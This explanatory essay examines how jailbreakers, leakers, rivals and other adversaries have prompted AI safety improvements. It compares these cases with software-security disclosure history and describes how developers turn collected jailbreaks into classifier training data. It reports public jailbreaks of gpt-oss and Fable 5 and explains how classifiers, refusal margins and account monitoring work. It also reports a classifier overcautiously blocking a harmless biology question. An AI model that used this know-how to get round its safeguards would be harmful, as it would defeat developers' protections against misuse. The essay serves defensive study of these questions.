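# Hostile and ill-intentioned actors whose actions strengthened AI safety

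## How a hostile act can lead to a safer system

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use of an AI model. Developers, the companies that build and run the models, design many safeguards before release. They add or strengthen others after somebody has attacked a model, leaked a document, filed a lawsuit, copied a product or embarrassed the company in public. An adversary is anyone who acts against a developer's wishes or interests, whether from malice, amusement, rivalry or principle. Some hostile acts leave AI systems safer, and others only do damage. To tell them apart, we have to estimate what would have happened without the act.

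### How developers protect a model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Much of what they can do is useful to honest and dishonest people alike. For example, a company and an attacker can both use a model to find security flaws in the company's software.

In training, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model until it tends to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The leading developers therefore now also use separate monitors.

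The main kind of monitor is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and runs classifiers on every request to it and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. When a classifier blocks something, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary lands in that band and gains little.

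This margin also restricts honest users. In June, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic retrained its biology classifier two months later and cut such downgrades by about 85%. Professional research in fields such as virology stayed blocked.

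A third layer works on accounts rather than single requests, because a pattern over weeks can reveal a purpose that no single message does. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can act against the account. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Human reviewers can check doubtful cases. They may judge ambiguity better than software, but they are slow and have to read other people's conversations, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum notes in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

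Engineers compare layered safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and they hope the holes do not line up. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that much of this protection is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can switch off the outside filters and train away the refusals.

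A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a whole range of harmful requests. A jailbreak that beats one layer of defence may still be stopped by another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports jailbreak tests on the model alone, with the classifiers that protect the public version switched off. Nobody expects a perfect defence. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, is quoted in the Communications of the ACM article *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* as saying that the question is how much effort a jailbreak takes, since enough effort deters many people.

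### Who the adversaries are

| Adversary | Usual motive | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and states | Money, intelligence, military or political advantage | Use a model for fraud, hacking or weapons work and hide the purpose |
| Pranksters | Amusement, attention | Push a public chatbot into offensive or absurd output |
| Jailbreak hobbyists | Curiosity, sport, standing among peers | Hunt for jailbreaks and often post them |
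| Leakers | Conscience, grievance | Pass internal documents or facts to outsiders |
| Hostile critics and litigants | Conviction that a developer does harm, compensation | Publish damaging tests, campaign, sue |
| Commercial rivals | Market position | Copy a model, probe a competitor's safeguards, report the failures |

Cybersecurity specialists have long sorted attackers in much this way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) separates hacktivists, who leak and deface for a cause, from thrill seekers and from insiders, whose access lets them do great damage with little skill. Zhang prefers to sort attackers by their means: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. That helps a developer decide what a safeguard must withstand. Motive is more useful for predicting whether an adversary who knows of a flaw will sell it, post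 it or report it.

Many hobbyists try to jailbreak chatbots. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in mid-2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter had tried jailbreaking, mostly out of curiosity, for fun or to get information. The survey counted any attempt to obtain something the chatbot had at first refused, so the figure includes many people who merely kept asking. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found that the more dedicated also did it out of curiosity and for fun, and that they wanted social credit and hoped to expose risks before they reach future systems.

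The motive behind an act does not determine its effect on safety. A well-meaning researcher who posts a working jailbreak before the developer can respond may help criminals, while a developer may learn more from a fraudster whose account leaves a clear trail than from a dozen friendly testers. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which sells its own AI models and also works with Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms during routine coding in exchange. The classifier blocks the same technique whether the researchers acted as partners or as competitors.

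### From the act to a lasting fix

For a hostile act to improve safety, five things have to happen in order, and the sequence can fail at any of them.

1. An adversary acts. Nothing begins if the safeguards look so laborious to beat that the adversary goes elsewhere.
2. The act exposes a flaw. A criminal who keeps a working method secret and leaves no trace exposes nothing.
3. Someone able to fix the flaw notices it. This fails when a report reaches nobody responsible.
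4. That person or company makes a fix. It may judge the fix too expensive, or it may have no means of applying one.
5. The fix outlasts the case. A patch that blocks one wording, or that the developer forgets when it trains the next model, does not.

The third step fails more often than an outsider would expect. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, sent the developer xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). This is one report to one company, but he sent it to the address xAI gave for such problems.

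The fourth step fails most clearly when a model's weights are published. A developer can update a filter or close an account the same day if it hosts the model itself, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. An attack on a model with published weights can therefore at best improve the next release.

On the fifth step, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training against known jailbreaks can become a repeated cycle of attacks and fixes, and may miss new kinds of attack. OpenAI applies one remedy from software engineering by keeping jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running them against new models, so that old vulnerabilities do not return unnoticed.

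### Did the act make anyone safer?

A completed chain shows that an act led to a fix. It leaves open whether people ended up better off, and for that a sum is needed:

*net effect = harm avoided because the fix came sooner or went further − harm the act did − harm the act encouraged*

The first term compares what happened with what would have happened without the act, which economists call the counterfactual. The second covers victims of the act itself, and the third covers imitators, including people who learn that attacking a company brings rewards. Any burden the fix places on honest users, such as a stricter classifier blocking harmless questions, is not part of the sum and needs to be listed separately.

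An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the first term. Criminals have secretly found a way around a classifier and use it for fraud that costs victims $100,000 a month. A hobbyist discovers the same technique and posts it online. Copycats cause another $300,000 of losses before the developer closes the gap, and the publicity leads to attacks on other companies' models that cost $100,000.

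| Invented figures | Otherwise unfixed for 12 more months | A friendly tester would have reported it, for a fix 2 months later | As before, but the developer also closes related flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $1,200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Harm done | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Harm encouraged | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Net effect | +$800,000 | −$200,000 | +$400,000 |

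The hobbyist does the same thing in all three columns. With a simple patch, the post does net good only if it brings the fix forward by more than four months. In the last column, the developer rebuilds the classifier, which also blocks related techniques that would have cost victims another $600,000, so the post does net good again.

Security researchers have argued over this sum for two decades. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software and must choose between telling the vendor and keeping quiet. Telling leads to an announcement and a patch. Attackers learn from the announcement, many users patch late, and the resulting break-ins cost *C*<sub>pub</sub>. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, with probability *p*. In that case there is a period of secret exploitation,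 costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>, and the public phase follows anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

Whether disclosure reduces harm overall depends on *p*. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 software flaws in *Taking Stock* (2017) and found that independent parties had rediscovered 12.7% of them, with a high of 21.9% for Android. If *p* is 12.7%, secret exploitation has to do nearly seven times as much harm as public exploitation for disclosure to reduce harm overall.

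AI has since made rediscovery more common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in spring 2026 that two people now find the same bug daily, something that "never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). At Samba, a widely used file-sharing project, perhaps a third of valid security bugs are reported more than once, according to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026). *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether other models could find 95 real flaws that AI systems had already discovered. They found most of them across multiple runs, though not in any single run, and they had the advantage of being given the vulnerable files. At a rediscovery rate of one third, secret exploitation need only be twice as harmful as public exploitation to satisfy Rescorla's inequality.

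But whether a high rate of rediscovery favors disclosure depends on who the second finder would be. Rescorla assumed it would always be an attacker, which tilts the result towards disclosure. If it would have been another friendly researcher, the flaw would have been fixed anyway, and the first finder only brought the fix forward by a few weeks. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, therefore ties a report's value to the chance that attackers would have used the flaw before another benign finder reported it. Duplicate reports to a project mostly come from benign finders, and it is much harder to know how many attackers have found the same flaw.

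Jailbreaks differ from software bugs in two ways that change the balance of harm and benefit from disclosing them. First, much of the harm Rescorla counts after a bug becomes public comes from machines whose owners have not installed the patch, whereas a developer that hosts its model can protect every user at once. A private report about a hosted model should therefore do little harm, but a public post before the fix brings that harm back. Second, a model can have a great many jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. When an attacker has a hundred ways in, closing one avoids almost no harm, so the benefit has to come from fixes that block more than the technique that prompted them.

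The harm term also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in common logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Two traps in the success stories

Accounts of attacks that improved safety are subject to selection bias. Developers have reason to publicise attacks they answered well, and attackers have reason to claim credit. Attacks that hurt people and changed nothing are less likely to be retold, and undetected attacks are not reported at all. Secrecy also hides some successes. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find weapons-related jailbreaks under non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has resolved. The public record therefore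 omits both successes and failures, though probably more of the failures.

The other mistake is to assume that an attack caused every safety improvement that followed it. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, when the public could not yet attack that model. Someone who looked only at dates might credit the next jailbreak with whatever that larger team released afterwards. Rescorla found no good data to support the common claim in security that public embarrassment forces vendors to write better software, and found some anecdotes of vendors who were indifferent to it.

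Comparing similar cases shows more about what caused a safety improvement than the order of events does. After the US government's intervention led to the brief suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model without signing an agreement. Its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons stayed closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. They are campaigning for open channels, and two programmes at one company are weak evidence. Still, the closed programme gives some idea of what the cybersecurity channel might have looked like without that pressure.

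## What software security learned from its attackers

Lockmakers and software companies faced pressure from outsiders long before AI developers did, so their records are long enough to compare what attackers exposed with what happened afterwards.

### The lock controversy of 1851

For decades the London lockmaker Bramah & Co. displayed a lock in its shop window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool that picked it. Its rival Chubb & Son sold a "detector lock" that jammed when someone tampered with it. A newspaper of the time, reprinted in Cabinet (2006), recalled that Britons had considered both locks "quite as impregnable as Gibraltar".

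Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American who represented the lockmaker Day & Newell, opened a Chubb lock and a Bramah lock during the Great Exhibition of 1851. The Chubb took him under thirty minutes, and the Bramah took 51 hours spread over 16 days (Churchill 2015, *The spectacle of security*). Hobbs had locks of his own to sell, and the British firms disputed his success. Bramah & Co. objected that only an experimenter could have such long and undisturbed access.

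The Times worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists refused to explain Hobbs's methods. Hobbs and Dodd replied in 1853 in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already knew more about it than locksmiths could teach them. They argued that dishonest people would be the first to use a lock's weakness, so secrecy harmed only the honest buyer. They compared this to exposing the adulteration of milk, which had taught milkmen nothing new but had taught customers to be careful. They departed from this principle in a footnote about a new lock, where they mentioned a way for a thief to make a false key but declined to describe it.

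Lockmakers did respond. Chubb bought another inventor's patent for a part that closes the keyhole around an inserted tool. It also altered its detector after admitting that the original gave a lock-picker some guidance. Patent applications for locks rose in the 1850s, though a new patent law also encouraged them.

Burglars, however, rarely picked good locks. The safe-maker George Price made numerous enquiries and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. He later examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found two that involved lock-picking. In the Cornhill burglary of 1865, the thieves ignored the lock and forced the safe open with metal wedges. Churchill argues that the contests may even have made things worse by leading makers to focus on locks and neglect the safes.

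Hobbs exposed a real flaw and the lockmakers produced lasting fixes, but the fixes prevented little crime. Neither side had predicted this. The Times feared imitators, who did not appear, and Hobbs and Dodd assumed that criminals were already using what they knew.

### The Morris worm and CERT

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It exploited weak passwords and flaws in common network software, and it kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. A jury convicted Morris, though according to the University of St Andrews' *The first Internet worm (1988)* he meant no harm and was experimenting with what was possible.

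University engineers worked out within days how to stop the worm, but they struggled to share the instructions because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried them. Before the end of the year DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT gave people who found flaws a place to report them, passed the reports to vendors and published advisories.

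The worm also changed what researchers thought was worth studying. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist who analysed it, recalls in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that his advisers had seen "no future" in applied security research. After the worm, he says, many people suddenly realised that networked computers needed a different kind of security. Programming habits changed less, and some modern software still contains the kinds of flaw the worm used. The internet was growing quickly enough that some other incident would probably have led to a body like CERT within a few years. Morris made this happen sooner, when an outage did far less damage than it would have later.

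### From full disclosure to deadlines

CERT at first kept each flaw secret until the vendor fixed it and set no time limit, so some vendors took months or years. In 1993 frustrated researchers got an alternative called Bugtraq, a mailing list where they could publish flaws in detail. Many practised full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw immediately instead of waiting for a fix. A second list, Full Disclosure, started in 2002, and Rescorla counted more than 1,600 messages on it in one month.

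Some vendors took or threatened legal action over the disclosure of flaws in their products. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened a research group called SnoSoft under copyright and computer-crime law after somebody connected with the group published an attack on a Hewlett-Packard operating system. The company backed down within days. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from his job to give a conference talk about weaknesses in Cisco's routers. Cisco had the pages about his talk torn out of the printed conference materials and went to court. Lynn agreed not to discuss the subject further, but he had already given the talk, and the lawsuit had drawn much more attention to it.

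Security specialists disagreed about full disclosure. Bruce Schneier called it a "damned good idea", while Marcus Ranum doubted that years of it had made anyone more secure. A Microsoft blog post, *Attackers vuln finders and exploits it just aint fair* (2007), argued that both were at least partly wrong and that the costs were very uneven. Finding a flaw might cost a few thousand dollars, but the vendor then has to write and test a patch, and every customer has to install it.

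The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period, called an embargo. CERT adopted a standard limit of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a team Google founded in 2014 to find flaws in its own and other companies' software, allowed 90 days and then published whether or not a patch existed. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix. Microsoft complained publicly, and Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for patches that were nearly ready.

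A deadline is useful because the vendor pays for the patch while customers suffer most of the losses from an attack, so a vendor left to itself may wait too long. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this problem with a social planner who sets the protected period and a vendor who responds to it. The period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. If it is too short, the vendor may release a poor patch, or users may face attacks without one.

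Publicity seems to make vendors patch faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were also faster when CERT had handled the flaw, so a trusted intermediary may help too. However, flaws were not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure. Researchers may have been quicker to publish flaws that were easy to fix, which would account for some of the 29 days.

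Publicity also speeds up attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws made public through full disclosure with those handled through a more limited process. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws were likely to start sooner, and they spread faster and reached more of the target systems. The total volume of attacks did not change, but more of them came early, when fewer users had installed a patch. Together, the two findings favour a deadline over immediate publication. A vendor that expects publication has a reason to hurry, and if it meets the deadline, attackers learn of the flaw only when the patch is ready.

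### Paying the people who find flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that meet published rules. Bramah's firm had offered its 200 guineas as an advertisement and hoped never to pay. Netscape wanted people to find flaws, and in October 1995 it offered cash for serious security bugs in a test version of its web browser and merchandise for lesser ones. Few large companies followed for years. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, began paying $500 a flaw in 2004, and Google started a programme for its Chrome browser in 2010.

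By then brokers were also buying flaws from the people who found them, sometimes on behalf of governments that wanted to use them. In 2009 three well-known researchers announced that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". Microsoft did not offer bounties until June 2013, when Katie Moussouris, who had argued for them inside the company, launched its first programmes. One paid up to $11,000 for flaws in a preview of Internet Explorer 11. Brokers had little interest in flaws that might disappear before the final release, so Microsoft could buy them early with little competition. Another paid up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated the general protections built into Windows. Reports of such techniques could help Microsoft block a whole family of attacks.

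Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined the Chrome and Firefox programmes in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190. These were roughly a quarter of the flaws listed in each browser's security advisories. Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year, which compares well with hiring full-time researchers. The study counted flaws but could not measure how many of them attackers would otherwise have used.

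In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng analysed data from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. They estimated that a 10% increase in payments brings in only 1 to 2% more reports. Many participants evidently also want experience, reputation or an interesting problem, which helps organisations with small budgets. Paying bounties can also reward the wrong conduct. In 2016, Uber used its bounty programme to pay people who had stolen its data.

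### Does finding flaws use them up?

Finding flaws makes a program safer in the long run only if it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers. Rescorla's *Paper announcement* (2004) presented the Bugtraq list with an unwelcome argument that the number left might not fall noticeably.

Rescorla selected the programs with the most entries in a public database of flaws. He used the release date of the earliest affected version to estimate when each flaw first appeared, which left him with 1,391 usable cases. If researchers were depleting a limited supply of flaws, reports about any one release should have become rarer as it aged. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped the flaws by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline in all his tests.

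He then gave the opposite view its best chance. He pooled all the data, although he knew that this would exaggerate any decline, and fitted a curve in which the rate of discovery falls exponentially:

rate = *A* × *e*<sup>−*t*/*θ*</sup>, with *θ* = 48.6 months

On this curve, finders take *θ* × ln 2, or about 2.8 years, to discover half of the remaining flaws. (The paper's text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, friendly researchers don't always reduce harm by publishing first, because publishing causes harm now, while keeping quiet postpones it, and economists usually discount future costs by 3 to 12% a year. At a 3% discount rate, disclosure reduces harm only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% more costly than discovery by a friendly researcher. At a 12% rate, it has to be at least 52% more costly.

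That threshold is much lower than the sevenfold ratio that follows from a 12.7% chance of rediscovery, because here attackers eventually find every bug. Rescorla still doubted that the real ratio would reach it. He argued that victims tend to notice secret attacks fairly soon, while many machines stay unpatched for months after an announcement. One critic, Thor Lancelot Simon, replied on a mailing list that in his experience different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study.

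Ozment and Schechter published the main reply, *Milk or Wine*, in 2006. They objected that flaw databases often omit older affected versions, which makes flaws look younger than they are. They instead traced flaws by hand through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that researchers had found about two-thirds of the original flaws.

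The improvement was slow. Half of the original flaws reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but the larger data set showed that his estimate was wrong.

OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because less careful projects would have had little hope if even OpenBSD's flaws had not become rarer. They could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla and the web server Tomcat the number of fixes moved in proportion to the number of people making them. More effort can also make software look less secure, as happened with the encryption library OpenSSL. After the discovery of Heartbleed,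 a severe flaw, in 2014, its developers became far more active, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, so anyone judging OpenSSL by its count of known flaws would have thought it was getting worse.

Longer records support Ozment and Schechter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in Firefox over nine. Both programs became more secure with age, though new code was not necessarily safer than old code. Finding flaws therefore appears to leave fewer to be found, at least in well-maintained software that changes little. Rescorla's question about harm is harder to settle because none of these studies measured how many attacks the fixes prevented.

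### Where the comparison with AI fails

A programmer can usually remove a software flaw completely by finding the faulty lines and changing them, then check that the attack no longer works. But about 7% of security fixes in open-source software don't completely close the hole, and nearly 5% damage the program in some way. Nobody can find such lines in a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. The developer has to retrain the model or a safety classifier on examples, then measure how often the jailbreak still succeeds.

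A fix for an AI system rarely blocks an attack technique every time, which matters against a persistent attacker. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts with a certain technique. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Similar attempts tend to fail together, so the real chance may be lower, and the developer can close the account long before the hundredth try. Even so, this kind of fix needs account monitoring to back it up, which a good software patch does not. It also tends to block some honest requests, whereas software patches seldom take away anything users wanted.

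Software's slow improvement with age may not apply to AI either. At the end of the OpenBSD study, 61% of the code had not changed since the start, so a flaw fixed in the first year was still fixed in the eighth. AI developers replace their models much more often (Claude Fable 5 had two successors within six months), and they have to carry each fix over to the next model.

People also agree less about what counts as a flaw in an AI model than in other software. If a program lets a stranger read private files, almost everyone will call it a bug, though the vendor and the person who found it might argue about how serious it is. But when a model explains how a common type of cyberattack works, one developer may see a jailbreak that needs fixing and another a useful lesson for students.

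One jailbreak technique can work against models from several developers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that attacks developed on openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots. Software has shared flaws too. Heartbleed affected a large part of the web, but the OpenSSL team could write one patch for everybody. With a shared jailbreak, each developer has to build and test its own defence. The first to announce a fix may alert attackers to try the technique on everyone else's models, so an embargo has to include competitors.

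## Jailbreak communities and what developers do with their attacks

A jailbreak is usually text, so anyone who sees one online can copy it and try it. People began posting jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers had not asked for this testing, but some found the results useful.

### Who posts jailbreaks

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, created Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add their own and vote others up or down based on how well they worked. Albert told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer was "like a video game" because it felt like unlocking the next level. His newsletter soon had several thousand followers. The site stopped updating after May 2023, and Albert later went to work for Anthropic.

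*Summon a Demon and Bind it* draws on interviews from December 2022 and January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The 28 participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. Developers consulted a few prolific posters' collections of jailbreaks, because the companies urgently needed people who could find such flaws and had hardly any.

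The study describes the activity as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits that relies heavily on teamwork. "Non-malicious" describes the people who agreed to take part. Someone planning fraud would be unlikely to join a recorded video call with researchers, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common criminal motives were.

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

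The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. But 28 accounts, or 3.5%, kept revising their jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced an average of nine each. Together they produced roughly 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the total. The 131 "jailbreak communities" in the study are groups of prompts that an algorithm identified as having similar wording, not groups of people.

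Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Discord and Reddit. From September, more than three quarters came from websites where users publish and rate prompts of all kinds. These sites made jailbreaks easier to find for people who didn't belong to any community.

Both studies cover an early period of jailbreaking. BASI, a Discord server for jailbreakers, has 40,000 members, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, an interview with two of its leading figures. In the 2023 data, the largest Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking had 13,500. A smaller group, BT6, has 28 members and vets them for skill and integrity.

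Criminals have organised as well. Open Measures, a company that tracks attackers across social media, found jailbreakers mainly on Discord, Telegram and the anonymous forum 4chan. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios said that jailbreaking had once been "a niche community interest" and now has a division of labour, with each platform playing its own role. Open Measures works in threat intelligence, so it has some interest in describing a large threat, but its account provides information missing from the interviews.

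A jailbreaker's motives affect whether they share a method. Someone who jailbreaks for fun or status has a reason to post the method, since posting it can earn votes. Someone who wants to sell access to a jailbroken model has a reason to keep it private, because developers can block a public method and competitors can copy it. Some jailbreakers simply resent restrictions. Others object on political grounds to a few companies deciding what a model may tell people. They tend to publish on principle, even when they could get paid for a private report.

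### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known member of this last group calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He is active in BASI and leads BT6, and he describes jailbreaking as liberating the models. He has published many of his prompts. In Latent Space, he and his collaborator John V said that they turned down corporate work and would not join projects that kept their data closed. For the same reason, Pliny did not enter a public contest to break Anthropic's classifiers.

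Pliny's work has also attracted money from sources other than AI developers. In June 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a round of grants for open-source AI. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) named Pliny among the researchers whose experiments often reveal unexpected abilities in models.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with published weights, and offered $500,000 in a red-teaming challenge for people who reported new risks. On 6 August Pliny announced on X that he had jailbroken the models and obtained material on illegal drugs, firebombs, a nerve agent and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) pointed out that he posted this publicly instead of submitting it to OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss performed about as well on standard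 jailbreak tests as o4-mini, one of its hosted models.

This particular post probably did little damage. The weights of gpt-oss were public, so an embargo would have protected few copies, and nobody needed a jailbreak to remove the refusals. For the same reason, the post could not make gpt-oss much safer. At most, it gave OpenAI an example to train against in its next release, which a private report would also have done.

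In June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. He published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that he had jailbroken its safety systems. It said he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Its review of recent usage found no case of someone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

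Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Training a model to refuse is a safeguard, so getting past a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though it may be a minor one if the classifiers keep working and the answers give no real help to a criminal. Outsiders could not settle the factual part, because Pliny offered selected screenshots and Anthropic a summary of its own records. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote simply that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

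The disagreement also affects whether flaws get fixed, because a developer who doesn't accept that a flaw exists has little reason to act on a report of it. In the same month, Anthropic did accept what Amazon's researchers had found and fixed the flaw.

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it for a disclosure period. This was much closer than his gpt-oss post to the coordinated disclosure that software researchers practise, but nobody else can check the claim during the embargo.

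Pliny has said that developers never fully patched his jailbreaks. This could easily be true even if the patches helped, since a fix for an AI model rarely stops a technique every time. Judging his statement would require knowing how often the old techniques still succeed and how much useful information they produce.

### How a published attack becomes a defence

To block a technique and not just one wording of it, a developer needs many examples, including versions that nobody has posted yet. Two research projects from 2024 show how to get them. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues built a large public training set. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues, including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, tested how much a developer could do with very few examples.

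Developers first collect attacks, which they can take from forums, private reports and records of their own users' conversations. Jiang and colleagues used two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. Nobody had hired these users or told them to attack anything, so they used methods that ordinary people had thought of or picked up elsewhere. Both collections came from services that told users they were recording, which may have kept away people with serious criminal plans.

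Some attacks get into training data without anyone choosing them, because AI companies train models on text from the web, which now contains many published jailbreaks. Latent Space reports that models have learned a decorative line from Pliny's prompts so well that it appears in WhatsApp messages without being requested. This exposure doesn't defend a model against the attacks, because nothing in the training text indicates that it should refuse them.

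The second step is to group the attacks by type. Otherwise, the most copied jailbreak would dominate the training set and rarer ones would hardly count. Because many attacks combine several tactics, Jiang and colleagues had a language model list the tactics in each attack. This produced about 105,000 descriptions, many of them the same tactic in different words. Merging the duplicates left about 5,700 distinct groups.

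Developers then generate variants of the attacks. Peng and colleagues, who call this step "proliferation", gave a language model an example of a jailbreak and had it write similar ones for other harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues combined tactics from different groups, which can produce attacks that no user has tried. Their method found up to 4.6 times as many varied and successful attacks as earlier automated methods.

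The developer can then train the model on the results by pairing each attack with a suitable refusal, or train a safety classifier on them by labeling each attack as something to block. A classifier is usually quicker to update because it is smaller, and retraining it does not risk changing how the main model writes or reasons.

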